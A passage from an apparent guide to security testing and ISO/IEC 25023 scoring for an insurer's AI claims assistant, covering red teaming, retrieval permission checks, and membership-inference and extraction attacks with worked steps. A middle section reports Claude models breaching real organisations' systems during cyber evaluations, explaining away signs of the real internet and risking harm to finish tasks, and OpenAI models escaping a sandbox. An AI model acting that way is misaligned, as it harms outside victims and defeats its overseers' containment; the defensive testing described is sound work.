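The insurer needs to test the assistant's components both separately and together. Testing the whole assistant can reveal a leak without showing which component to repair, and testing the model alone can miss a leak from the retrieval store because the model has no access to the store during that test.

ISO/IEC suggest sorting risks by the part of the system where they arise: development or operational processes, AI functions such as decisions and reasoning, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs. The backdoor is a risk in the model, and the administrator's hidden change is a risk in the processes. The false payment starts with the document, which is an input, and the damage occurs in the outputs.

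The specification also adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual stages of software testing, between unit testing and integration testing. Data quality testing is meant to avoid deriving a poor model from poor data. Model testing typically deals with risks such as incorrect results and bias. The insurer has to add security to both, for example as follows.

| Stage | What the testers examine | Security test |
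|---|---|---|
| Data quality testing | Past claims | Review where the records came from and who could have altered them |
| Model testing | Original and fine-tuned weights | Check that the download is the file the supplier published; look for past claimants' details and hidden behaviour in the model's answers |
| Integration testing | Assistant, store and tools together | Attempt what the permission table forbids, both through the assistant and directly |
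| System testing | A complete test copy | Play each of the attackers in turn |
| Acceptance testing | The live configuration | Confirm with invented customers that the live permissions match the table |
| Operation | Whatever has changed, and everything connected to it | Repeat the tests that the change affects |

According to ISO/IEC, repeating the initial model tests periodically is essential for the model to perform consistently in production. Security tests also need repeating whenever the system changes. If the insurer gives the assistant a fourth tool, for sending emails, the weights stay the same and every model test would give the same result. But leaked data that used to reach only one claimant's screen can now be emailed to any address, so the integration and system tests are out of date from the day the tool goes live.

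### Review, scanning, penetration testing and red teaming

In a *review*, people read designs, settings and records without running the system. A reviewer can see that the assistant's account has permission to open all 20,000 files, or that the three administrators share a login. She can find such faults before the system is built, when they are easiest to correct, but she cannot tell how the model will respond to a devious question.

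*Vulnerability scanning* uses a program to check the system for known weaknesses, such as outdated server software or a default password. It uses few enough resources to run every night. Some scanners also send known hostile prompts to a language model. However, a scanner has no record of what the insurer has authorised, so it will not detect a problem when the assistant shows a claimant her neighbour's file.

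In *penetration testing*, skilled people try to break in, within a scope and time agreed with the owner. They can combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. A reviewer might accept that claimants can upload any document and that the assistant reads every document in a file before paying. A penetration tester will try to use the two together to obtain a payment. If she succeeds, she has proved that a route exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out, because she may just not have found it in the time she had.

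*Red teaming* starts from an attacker's goal, such as getting twenty false claims paid within a fortnight without anyone noticing. The team may use any method within the agreed limits, so the exercise also tests whether the insurer's staff detect the attack and how they respond. Some of the findings will concern the company rather than the product, for instance if the team persuades a claims handler to reveal her password.

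People often use "red teaming" more loosely for AI systems, to mean any attempt to make a model produce something it should not. A supplier that reports its model "passed red teaming" may mean that a team spent a month attacking the complete system, or that somebody typed in hostile prompts for an afternoon.

An international specification may eventually narrow this usage. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for it, TS 42119-7, which is meant to cover the terminology of AI red teaming and how to plan an assessment, carry it out and report the findings. In August 2026, the German standards institute DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage, on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. A further part, on systems that answer text prompts with text, is also still a work item and is meant to build on the red-teaming part. Until these documents are published, nobody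 can claim to have red-teamed the claims assistant in conformity with 42119-7, and the buyer of such a test has to describe what she wants herself.

She also has to decide how much the testers should know. In *black-box* testing they have only what an attacker in the chosen position would have, perhaps a claimant's login. In *white-box* testing they also get the design, the code, the system instructions and the weights. The second term can be confusing, because ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 uses white-box testing of neural networks to mean measuring how much of the network a set of test inputs exercises. A high result on that measure does not show who can read the claim files.

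Black-box testing is often less realistic than testing with inside knowledge, although it looks more so. The insurer pays for perhaps ten days of testing, while a patient attacker may have half a year. If the testers spend six of their ten days working out what a disgruntled former administrator already knows, the insurer has paid mostly for guesswork. In the case of the claims assistant, every attacker can study the original model at leisure. When the aim is to find weaknesses, it makes sense to give the testers the weights, the instructions and the permission table. A black-box exercise is more useful afterwards, to check whether the staff notice an attack by someone they know nothing about.

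The insurer can check the finished plan against an independent list of tests. The *AI Testing Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, sorts tests into four groups: application, model, infrastructure and data. The insurer's plan has tests in all four, but it does not yet cover membership inference, which means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. This was easy to miss because the permission table lists who may read the past claims, and someone can infer that a person once made a claim without reading any of them. The insurer adds a test for membership inference at the model-testing stage.

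The guide also covers bias and invented answers, which are not part of security under 25010. A single pass rate for the whole list would therefore mix several qualities, so the insurer should use the guide to fill the gaps in its tests but keep its own headings. Covering every heading does not make the testing thorough, because a team can mark a heading as covered after a single prompt.

### Keeping the test within its own authorisation

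Most of what testers do in a security test would be a breach without permission. The insurer can permit attacks only on its own systems. Before testing the systems of the bank that receives the payment orders or the company that hosts the servers, the testers need written permission from that organisation.

Tests can overstep such limits by accident. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems while it was evaluating the models' hacking skills. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The prompt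 also set no limits on where a model could search, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.

Such accidents were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. But a developer may run an evaluation thousands of times, and the victims may not notice. Two of the organisations knew nothing of the activity until Anthropic contacted them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the original search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

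In July Anthropic had regarded the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded in the later assessment that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

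Isolation therefore comes first when planning a test, because it works regardless of what a model concludes about its surroundings. A written scope is weaker protection. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to rely on instructions alone to contain a test.

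Isolation can fail as well. Anthropic's review followed a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI, whose models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices:

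- The environment has no internet access by default, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and it does so as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
- The testers confirm beforehand that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may go looking for another.
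- A monitor follows each run as it happens, ends it if it leaves the agreed scope and alerts a person.

All of this applies to the claims assistant, particularly if the testers use an AI agent for the attacks. The insurer builds a test copy with invented claim files and connects the payment tool to a dummy bank. Before each session, a tester tries to reach an outside address from the copy and confirms that she cannot. She also checks that the dummy bank is running, because an agent told to obtain a payment might otherwise try to get one from somewhere else.

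The monitor should watch network connections and payment orders rather than rely on the agent's explanation of its actions. Anthropic later tried one kind of monitor on the records, and it would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The acceptance test has to run on the live system, since testing a copy cannot show whether the live permissions are correct. The insurer creates two invented customers there and lets the testers try to open one customer's file from the other's login, with payments switched off. The written authorisation lists the accounts, systems, actions and hours allowed, and names a person who can stop the test at any time. If a real customer's file appears on a tester's screen, the authorisation requires her to stop, record only enough to prove that it happened, and call that person.

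## Measuring security with the ISO formulas

The tests in the insurer's plan will produce observations, such as a file that opened or a login that failed. ISO/IEC 25023 contains simple formulas for turning these into scores, most of them between 0 and 1. However, two scores of 0.99 can mean very different things.

### From a property to a score

Under the January 2026 draft of 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a tester first picks a *property to quantify*, something about the product that she can count or time. She then applies a measurement method, a fixed sequence of steps, to get a number called a *quality measure element*. A formula combines two or more of these elements into a score called a *quality measure*.

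For the privacy of claim files, the property measured is whether someone without permission can open a confidential item. The method is to log in as a person with no right to the item and try to open it. If a tester tries 200 items that should stay closed and 6 open, the two elements are A = 6 and B = 200. The formula for this measure is 1 − A/B, so the score is 1 − 6/200 = 0.97. Where A counts successes instead of failures, the formula is A/B.

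The tester can also get her counts without running the product. ISO/IEC call a measure *inherent* if it comes from reading designs, settings or code, and *behavioural* if it comes from running the system. They mark all 23 security measures in the draft as suitable for both methods. A score of 0.97 may therefore mean that a reviewer found six wrong entries in a list of permissions, or that a tester got six files out of the assistant. The two results should roughly agree on an ordinary file server, but they can differ widely when a language model controls what is revealed, because a reviewer can't tell from the settings how the model will respond to someone who keeps claiming to be authorised. An evaluator should therefore state which method she used.

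### The 2016 edition and its replacement

The current edition of 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2016) uses the 2011 quality model, so it has no measures for resistance. The 2026 draft adds three, as well as a set for safety. It also slightly changes the rules for claiming conformity. A late draft of the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2015) required evaluators to use every measure marked "generic" for the qualities they had chosen, or explain each omission. The 2026 draft recommends the generic measures as a baseline, and evaluators can adapt or exclude them if they justify doing so.

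The new edition has not come out yet. ISO/IEC opened the draft to a vote on 16 March 2026. By June the vote had closed, and ISO/IEC had renumbered the draft 25000-23. *BS ISO/IEC 25000-23*, a project page from the British standards body BSI, also lists a "25000-23.2", which suggests a second draft. The formulas below come from the January 2026 draft, and anyone who uses them should cite that draft because the final text may differ.

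The delay affects AI systems in particular. TS 25058, the ISO/IEC guide to evaluating them, gives no exact measurements or thresholds and mostly refers evaluators to the 2016 edition. An evaluator who uses only published ISO documents will find no measures listed under resistance.

### Scores for the claims assistant

The insurer's testers have listed 200 confidential items, of which 190 are documents in claim files. The other ten are the fine-tuned weights, the system instructions, two tool credentials, four files of training data and two logs. The testers have also listed 25 files that nobody should be able to alter without permission, 20 types of event that the logs should record, and five authentication mechanisms. They have made 1,000 attempts to break in.

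| Measure | Formula | A | B | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controllability | 1 − A/B | Confidential data items that someone can access without authorisation | Data items that require access control | 1 − 6/200 = 0.97 |
| Data integrity | 1 − A/B | Data items corrupted by unauthorised access, modification or deletion | Components that need a method of preventing internal data corruption | Not calculated |
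| Important executable file integrity | 1 − A/B | Important executable files modified or deleted through unauthorised access | Important executable files that need protection from this | 1 − 0/25 = 1.00 |
| User audit trail completeness | A/B | User accesses or activities that the logs record | User accesses or activities that the logs should record | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Authentication mechanism sufficiency | A/B | Authentication mechanisms in the product | Authentication mechanisms in the specification | 5/5 = 1.00 |
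| Resistance to hacker attacks | A/B | Penetration attempts that failed | All penetration attempts during security testing | 990/1,000 = 0.99 |

A manager who saw only these scores would probably have someone improve the logs, which scored lowest. The six open items may well be more urgent, since they could include other people's medical reports.

### What counts as one item

The access formula counts every item equally. If the testers could reach only the fine-tuned weights, the score would be 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. That is better than the 0.97 for six claim notes, although a thief with the weights could copy the whole model and search it at leisure for traces of 60,000 past claims.

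ISO/IEC allow evaluators to modify a measure if they give their reasons, so the insurer could count the weights as 50 items. The total would then be 249, and losing the weights would lower the score to 1 − 50/249 = 0.80. But the figure of 50 is a judgement that somebody will dispute. It is simpler to report the score with a list of the items that were open.

The formula also does not account for who can reach an item. A medical report that one handler can open outside her caseload lowers the score as much as a report that every claimant can open. The formula does not measure too little access either, which is also a failure under 25010, so an assistant that refused every request from everybody would score 1.00.

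ISO/IEC say B should generally come from the requirements or from standards. If the insurer had forgotten to list the logs as confidential, anyone could read them without lowering the score.

It is also unclear what counts as a data item. An annex to the draft defines the number of data items as a count of different "structures, classes, or formats of data", and lists the number of records separately. On that definition, all the medical reports together are one item. The insurer's 200 items would become perhaps ten: weights, instructions, credentials, training data, logs, and five kinds of claim document. If the six open documents are all medical reports, one item in ten has failed and the score is 0.90. If they include all five kinds of claim document, the score is 0.50. Because the same number of open documents can produce either score, a score means little unless the testers also report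 what they counted.

### Information spread through the weights

The 25010 definition of security covers "information and data", whereas the access formula counts only data items. This makes little difference in a claims database, where a diagnosis is stored in a particular field of a particular record. Fine-tuning a model on past claims, however, makes small changes to a very large number of weights. If the model has retained a past claimant's diagnosis, there is usually no single place in the weights that a tester could list or an administrator could delete. Yet another claimant may be able to obtain the diagnosis by asking the model questions, without opening the weights or the training data.

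If the insurer counts the weights as one item, such a leak changes the score little or not at all. The testers may decide that nobody accessed the item, since nobody obtained the file. If they decide that somebody did, the score falls by 1/200, whether the model reveals one diagnosis or a hundred.

Alternatively, the insurer could count each of the 60,000 past claims as an item. This is closer to what the claimants care about, but the testers can try only a sample. Whether an item "can be accessed" also no longer has a yes-or-no answer. A model might reveal a diagnosis once in 500 attempts, and a tester who asks ten times will most likely record it as protected.

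One way round this comes from work on whether AI systems give correct results. In *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (*Electronics*, 2026), Oviedo and colleagues run the tests for each requirement repeatedly and use a statistical formula to set the minimum number of runs. They count the requirement as met only if the share of successful runs exceeds a threshold. The insurer could similarly count a past claim as protected if the model reveals nothing from it in, say, 500 attempts, a check that another tester could repeat. An attacker willing to make 5,000 attempts might still succeed.

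### Controls that exist but may not work

The assistant's five authentication mechanisms are a password for claimants, a password with a one-time code for handlers, a hardware key for administrators, a certificate for the assistant's own account, and a signature check on files from the model supplier. All five are present, so the score is 1.00, and it would still be 1.00 if the system accepted "1234" as a password.

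An insurer can also score higher on this formula by specifying less. One that specifies a single password and provides it scores 1/1 = 1.00, while one that specifies six mechanisms and builds five scores 5/6 = 0.83. ISO/IEC acknowledge this problem in a note, explaining that security depends on the strength of the authentication, including whether it can combine several factors. Even so, this is one of the six security measures they "highly recommend", meaning that evaluators should always use it.

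About half of the 23 security measures share this weakness, because they compare the controls a product has with the controls it should have. The comparison is useful early on, when a missing control is easy to add. Once the system is running, a tester can test a control better by trying to get past it.

The audit trail score has a related problem. The assistant's logs record 18 of the 20 types of event, but the formula counts every type equally. If the missing two are payments and changes to permissions, the logs lack the entries an investigator is most likely to need. Logs that recorded all 20 types would score 1.00 even if the three administrators shared a login.

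For executable files, the formula counts damage but not attempts to cause it, so the score of 1.00 would be the same whether the testers had spent a week trying to replace the 25 files or had not tried at all. The insurer should therefore also report the attempts, for example "0 of 25 files altered in 40 attempts from a handler's account".

The insurer must also decide whether a weights file is "executable". It has included both the weights and the system instructions in its 25 files, because changing either one changes how the assistant behaves. A tester used to conventional software might leave the weights out, since they are normally data that another program loads.

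### The data integrity formula

Data integrity is the only integrity measure that ISO/IEC highly recommend, but the draft's formula, 1 − A/B, does not work because A is a number of data items and B is a number of components. Suppose four components of the assistant need protection against data corruption. If an intruder alters 12 claim notes, the score is 1 − 12/4 = −2, on a scale that should start at 0. If he alters only two notes in a store of 20,000 files, the score is 0.50.

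This looks like a copying error, because the next measure in the draft, internal data corruption prevention, has the same B. Dividing by the number of data items that need protection would fix the formula. Two altered notes among 20,000 items would then give 0.9999. That value makes arithmetic sense, but those two notes could be the ones that led to false payments.

The measure next to it also mixes units, because it divides the number of prevention methods in the product by the number of components that need one. An insurer could put four methods on the retrieval store and none on the other three components, and still score 4/4 = 1.00.

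### How the choice of attacks changes the score

In the 1,000 penetration attempts on the claims assistant, the testers tried 50 techniques 20 times each. Ten attempts succeeded, all using the same technique. The overall score was 0.99, although that technique worked half the time and the other 49 never worked.

The testers could also raise the score without improving the assistant. If they added 9,000 attempts of a kind they already knew would fail, the score would rise to 9,990/10,000 = 0.999. They might do this innocently, because an automated tool can send thousands of old attacks overnight, while a skilled person may need a day to develop a new one. The draft does not define an attempt, so that day's work and a single automated prompt may each count as one attempt.

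The measure also fits badly with resistance, the capability to keep operating under attack, because the formula counts an attempt as unsuccessful if it "did not penetrate the product". A flood of requests can stop the assistant for a whole day without penetrating it. If the testers include the flood among their attempts, they have to record it as a success for the assistant, which raises the score. A better measure for this kind of attack would be the share of ordinary customers' requests that the assistant answered during the flood.

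The draft's other two resistance measures do not fill this gap. One covers operating systems and supporting software with known vulnerabilities, and the other covers supporting software that exposes important information, such as passwords stored as readable text.

### Interpreting a score without a pass mark

ISO/IEC set no pass mark, but when a value is hard to understand by itself, they suggest comparing it with a requirement, a similar product or earlier values.

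A requirement does not have to be a ratio. The insurer could require that nobody without permission can reach the weights or the credentials, and set a separate limit for less sensitive items. Comparing products is harder than setting a requirement. If two vendors report resistance scores of 0.99 and 0.95 but each chose its own attacks, a buyer cannot tell which product is more secure.

Comparisons over time work better if the testers keep the same list of items and attacks. Even then, developers may fix only what the test revealed. If they block the exact wording of the ten successful attempts, the same thousand attempts will give 1.00 next month, although a slightly different wording might still get through. The testers need some new attacks each time and should report those results separately.

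Applying one quality's threshold to another is risky. According to the draft, functional accuracy values above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, depending on context. In its example, a system that misclassifies 10 of 100 images scores 0.9. The same score for access controllability would mean that 20 of the insurer's 200 confidential items were open to unauthorised access.

### Measures proposed for AI systems

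*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposes measures for the qualities that were new in 25010:2023 or 25059:2023 and had no formulas in the published standards. Most of them concern qualities other than security. For a system that continues to learn, for example, the paper suggests measuring its average accuracy over several tasks and how learning one task affects its performance on earlier and later ones. Its robustness measures cover errors in the model, unpredictable events and data that differ from the training data.

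Two sets of measures come under security. One measures resistance, which the paper interprets as an AI system's ability to "maintain functionality and security" during an attack. This is broader than the wording in 25010 and would cover the altered photograph of the dented car. These measures are clearly about security, since the paper's list of relevant attacks includes data poisoning, model theft, model extraction and attempts to exhaust a system's resources.

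The other set, from Guo and colleagues, measures intervenability by the share of interventions that succeed and the system's average response time. Suppose an operator of the claims assistant sends 50 stop commands and all of them work, 49 within two seconds and one after ten minutes. The success rate is 1.00 and the average response time is about 14 seconds, which does not show that the assistant once carried on making payments for ten minutes. The longest delay would be more informative. Both are useful measures of control over the system, but they do not measure its security because they ignore who sent the command. An intruder using an operator's stolen login would produce the same figures.

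The paper does not adapt the existing measures of confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability and authenticity to AI systems, and it acknowledges that this work remains to be done. It therefore does not explain how to count the information in a model's weights. Its own measures have not yet been tested empirically, and it presents them as a starting point for discussion.

For now, evaluators who want to measure leaks through a model's answers or tampering with its training data have to devise their own measures. The draft of ISO/IEC 25023 allows this if they define the measures according to ISO/IEC 25020 and 25021, the SQuaRE standards on the measurement framework and quality measure elements.

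## Testing for unauthorised access to data and models

The insurer's access score of 0.97 came from attempts to open 200 confidential items. In the simplest attempts, someone signs in and asks for a file. But information can also leak through what the model learned in training, through a copy built from its answers, or through theft of the weights. Login tests will not detect these leaks.

### Trying every cell of the permission table

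Of the 90 combinations in the insurer's permission table, 60 concern reading or using an asset. The tester tries each one with the relevant party's login. A cell that contains a condition needs at least two attempts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an officer who may see claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472.

Testers learn most from requests that fall just outside a user's permissions. Suppose claim 4471 passes to a colleague at noon and the first handler loses access to it. At 12:01 the tester, signed in as the first handler, asks for the claim twice, once in a new conversation and once in a conversation she opened that morning. The database may refuse both requests, but the assistant may still answer the second because the file's text is already in the conversation. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) lists this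 build-up of context among the weaknesses of AI agents and recommends checking permissions again at every turn.

A search can also leak information before the system opens any record. If a handler asks about "the Novak claim" and the assistant offers her a choice between "Jan Novak, water damage" and "Petr Novak, whiplash", it has revealed details of two people's claims, and she may be entitled to know about only one. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends checking permissions before the system displays the candidates.

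The tester makes each attempt twice with the same login, first through the assistant and then directly against the store. She also puts a unique invented phrase in every test file, such as "fell off a borrowed unicycle", and searches for it in the assistant's answer and in the text the store sent to the model. If the phrase reached the model but not the answer, the insurer should still count the attempt as a security failure, because the model only happened to leave the phrase out.

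### Checking permission when the system fetches a document

A retrieval store normally ranks passages by how well they match the question. If a claimant asks how much the insurer pays for whiplash, the best match may be in her neighbour's file. Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition into the search rule. For a question *q* from a user *u*, the store may return a document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

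where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the permission rule.

To test whether a permission check prevents unauthorised access, researchers put 300 invented documents from three departments into one system and asked 300 questions on behalf of users from the wrong department. Without the check, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions retrieved at least one passage that the user had no right to see. With the check, none did. The researchers also tried 90 hostile prompts, some of which claimed to come from somebody else or told the system to ignore its instructions. Without the check, 62 per cent of these prompts leaked restricted passages in one configuration and 80 per cent in another. With the check, none did. Ordinary questions leaked restricted passages more often than hostile prompts when there was no check, so a tester should start with ordinary questions.

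The check works against hostile wording because it ignores how a request is worded. The alternative is to give the model every passage and instruct it to reveal only what the user may see. *ARBITER* (2025) had a language model enforce access rules on an invented set of roles and documents, and the model was right 85 per cent of the time. Fixed rules did only slightly better on the same data. But a faulty rule fails in the same way every time, so a reviewer can find and correct it, whereas a model may refuse a request and then grant it when it is reworded. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a language model should never decide who ought to receive a document, and places a separate gate, which never reads the request, in front of the store.

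The check can run during the search or afterwards. Checking afterwards is easier to build, but *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that it still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of basic queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with either arrangement. The results may differ because the studies counted exposures at different stages. A check after the search can keep a passage from the user even though the store has already returned it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this later check insufficient alone, since nothing else keeps the passage from the model if it fails.

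A late filter can also return too few relevant passages. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the share of relevant passages that reached the user in the first five results fell from 100 per cent in a store of 100 passages to 10 per cent at 1,000 and 0.2 per cent at 50,000, because other people's passages had taken up places in the first five. A claimant owns one of the insurer's 20,000 files, so a late filter would usually return nothing to her.

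Checking during the search avoids this. In the same study, the check took about 19 milliseconds, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. The main drawback is upkeep, because each passage carries a label stating who may read it. If a handler with 300 claims of 40 passages each leaves, the insurer has to rewrite 12,000 labels, and the old permissions still apply until it has finished. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, removed such delays by keeping passages and permissions in one database, and report no leaks between customers in tests on 50,000 documents. Another option is a separate index for each role, but the system must then store a passage once for every role that shares it (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026, *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*).

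If every attempt gives the right result, the rules work for the logins, files and routes tested, but the files may still have the wrong labels. Arceo and Narsing tested an implementation of their own design and assume that every document is labelled with the correct owner. If a clerk files a doctor's letter under the wrong claim number, the system will show it to the wrong claimant without breaking any rule, so the insurer should also check a sample of labels by hand. *Permit* (2026) adds that filtering documents does not control what a model infers by combining permitted ones.

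### The DeepSeek database

Tests through DeepSeek's assistant would have missed a database that the Chinese AI developer had left open to the internet without a password. The security company Wiz described the exposure in January 2025, in *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database*. Wiz's researchers listed DeepSeek's public web addresses, checked which network ports responded, and found two unusual ones that led to the database. They could then send it commands from an ordinary browser. One table held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in readable text.

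Wiz says that it only listed the database's contents and that DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted the company. Outsiders do not know whether anyone else had found it first. The answer would not affect an assessment of confidentiality, because ISO/IEC 25010 requires that only authorised people *can* reach the data. The open database also threatened integrity, since a visitor could have changed or deleted its contents.

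This leak did not involve a model. The insurer's logs contain much the same material as DeepSeek's, so its testers should scan all its addresses from outside, without a login, and repeat the scan whenever someone sets up a server. The scan needs few resources, but it covers only the addresses the insurer has on record, so it will miss a forgotten server that an employee rented under his own name.

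### How membership inference works

Retrieval permissions do not protect information that fine-tuning stored in the weights. The smallest possible leak is membership, meaning whether a particular record was among the 60,000 past claims. Membership alone can be sensitive, because someone in a collection of injury claims has probably been injured.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines a membership inference attack as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and then guesses which kind of record it was.

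A model usually finds text from its training set more probable than new text. That alone is a poor clue, since any model finds a routine letter probable. The attacker needs to know how probable the record would be if the model had never seen it. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack estimates this in four steps:

1. Train many "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
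2. Measure each model's loss on the record. The loss is a number that falls as the model finds the text more probable.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the record, and another to the rest.
4. Measure the target model's loss and work out which curve it fits better.

Suppose the losses average 2.5 with the record and 3.0 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.6, it lies half a standard deviation from the first average and two from the second. The first curve is about 6.5 times as high there, so the record was probably in the training set. The attacker answers "member" whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold he chooses.

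Training shadow models takes a lot of compute. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that avoids them by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. The claims assistant is a good target for this attack because its original model is public.

The attacker runs the record through both models and notes the probability each assigns to every token (a word or part of a word). He keeps only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction was wrong, because both models tend to do well on easy words. He then adds up the rises in log-probability from the original model to the fine-tuned one and divides their total by the total of the falls. If the changes at four such tokens are +0.9, +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 1.8/0.2 = 9. For a claim that the model was not trained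 on, the changes might be +0.4, +0.1, −0.5 and −0.3, which gives 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6.

This attack needs the probabilities of individual tokens. An administrator or anyone who steals the weights can carry it out, but a claimant who sees only the assistant's text cannot. The insurer should give its testers the probabilities so that they can measure the worst-case leak.

### Scoring membership inference

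Average accuracy is a misleading score for this attack. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. Attack A identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while attack B is right 50.05 per cent of the time for everyone. B is useless, but A would expose 60 of the insurer's 60,000 past claims with certainty.

They therefore score an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members). Some apparently good attacks fail completely by this standard. One that used only loss was 60 per cent accurate on an image classifier, but it was right about only 48 per cent of the pictures it was most confident were members (the top 1 per cent).

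Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Their attack then found 66.3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 14.0 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the claims assistant leaked equally badly, the value of these rates to an attacker would depend on how many members were among his candidates:

| False-positive rate | 10,000 members, 10,000 others | 1,000 members, 99,000 others |
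|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,630 right, 100 wrong (98.5% of accusations correct) | 663 right, 990 wrong (40% correct) |
| 0.1% | 1,400 right, 10 wrong (99.3% correct) | 140 right, 99 wrong (59% correct) |

Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the middle column. The last column represents an attacker who starts from a long list of possible claimants. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) retested the likelihood-ratio attack in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, with members making up at most 10 per cent of the candidates. The share of accusations that were correct often fell substantially. The records that the attack flagged also varied considerably from one training run to the next, so deleting the flagged claims and retraining may expose others. Their experiments used images and purchase records, so the figures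 may not carry over to language models.

The insurer should also set aside a random selection of past claims before fine-tuning and use those as its non-members. If instead all the members dated from before 2025 and all the non-members from after, an attack could score well just by detecting the year.

The risk depends heavily on how the insurer trains the model. Large models usually see each text only once in their original training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test the likelihood-ratio attack under such conditions. The attack's chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member was better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but stayed below 0.7. In one small model, showing half the data twice instead of all of it once raised this chance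 from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, which makes it much riskier than the original training.

One defence is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Ilić and colleagues tested it on news articles at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For GPT-2, LoRA cut the share of training articles they could identify from 82.6 to 1.5 per cent, barely better than chance. For Llama 2, a model more than fifty times as large, the share fell from 99.0 to 17.6 per cent. LoRA therefore helps a lot, but an insurer that uses a large model should not expect protection as strong as GPT-2's.

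Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how well any attack can identify members of the training set. During training, the developer limits how far any one record can change the weights and adds random noise. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Apart from a tiny allowance, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack could find more than about 0.27 per cent of members, compared with the 14 per cent above. Differential privacy makes the model less accurate and requires much more computation. The guarantee normally covers single records, so a customer with five past claims gets weaker protection than a customer with one.

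Without such a guarantee, a low score shows only that one attack failed. In the Wikipedia test, Ilić and colleagues found 66.3 per cent of the members, while the best earlier attack found 17.5 per cent. An insurer relying on the earlier attack would have underestimated the leak by a factor of almost four.

### Recovering the training data itself

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record, whereas training-data extraction gets the model to produce it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how exposed a text was to membership inference and how easily they could extract it, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

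The usual test gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether it completes the record word for word. A tester who has the weights can calculate the chance of success directly instead of making thousands of attempts. Suppose a sentence containing a diagnosis has 30 tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8. The chance of producing the whole sentence in one attempt is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. An attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

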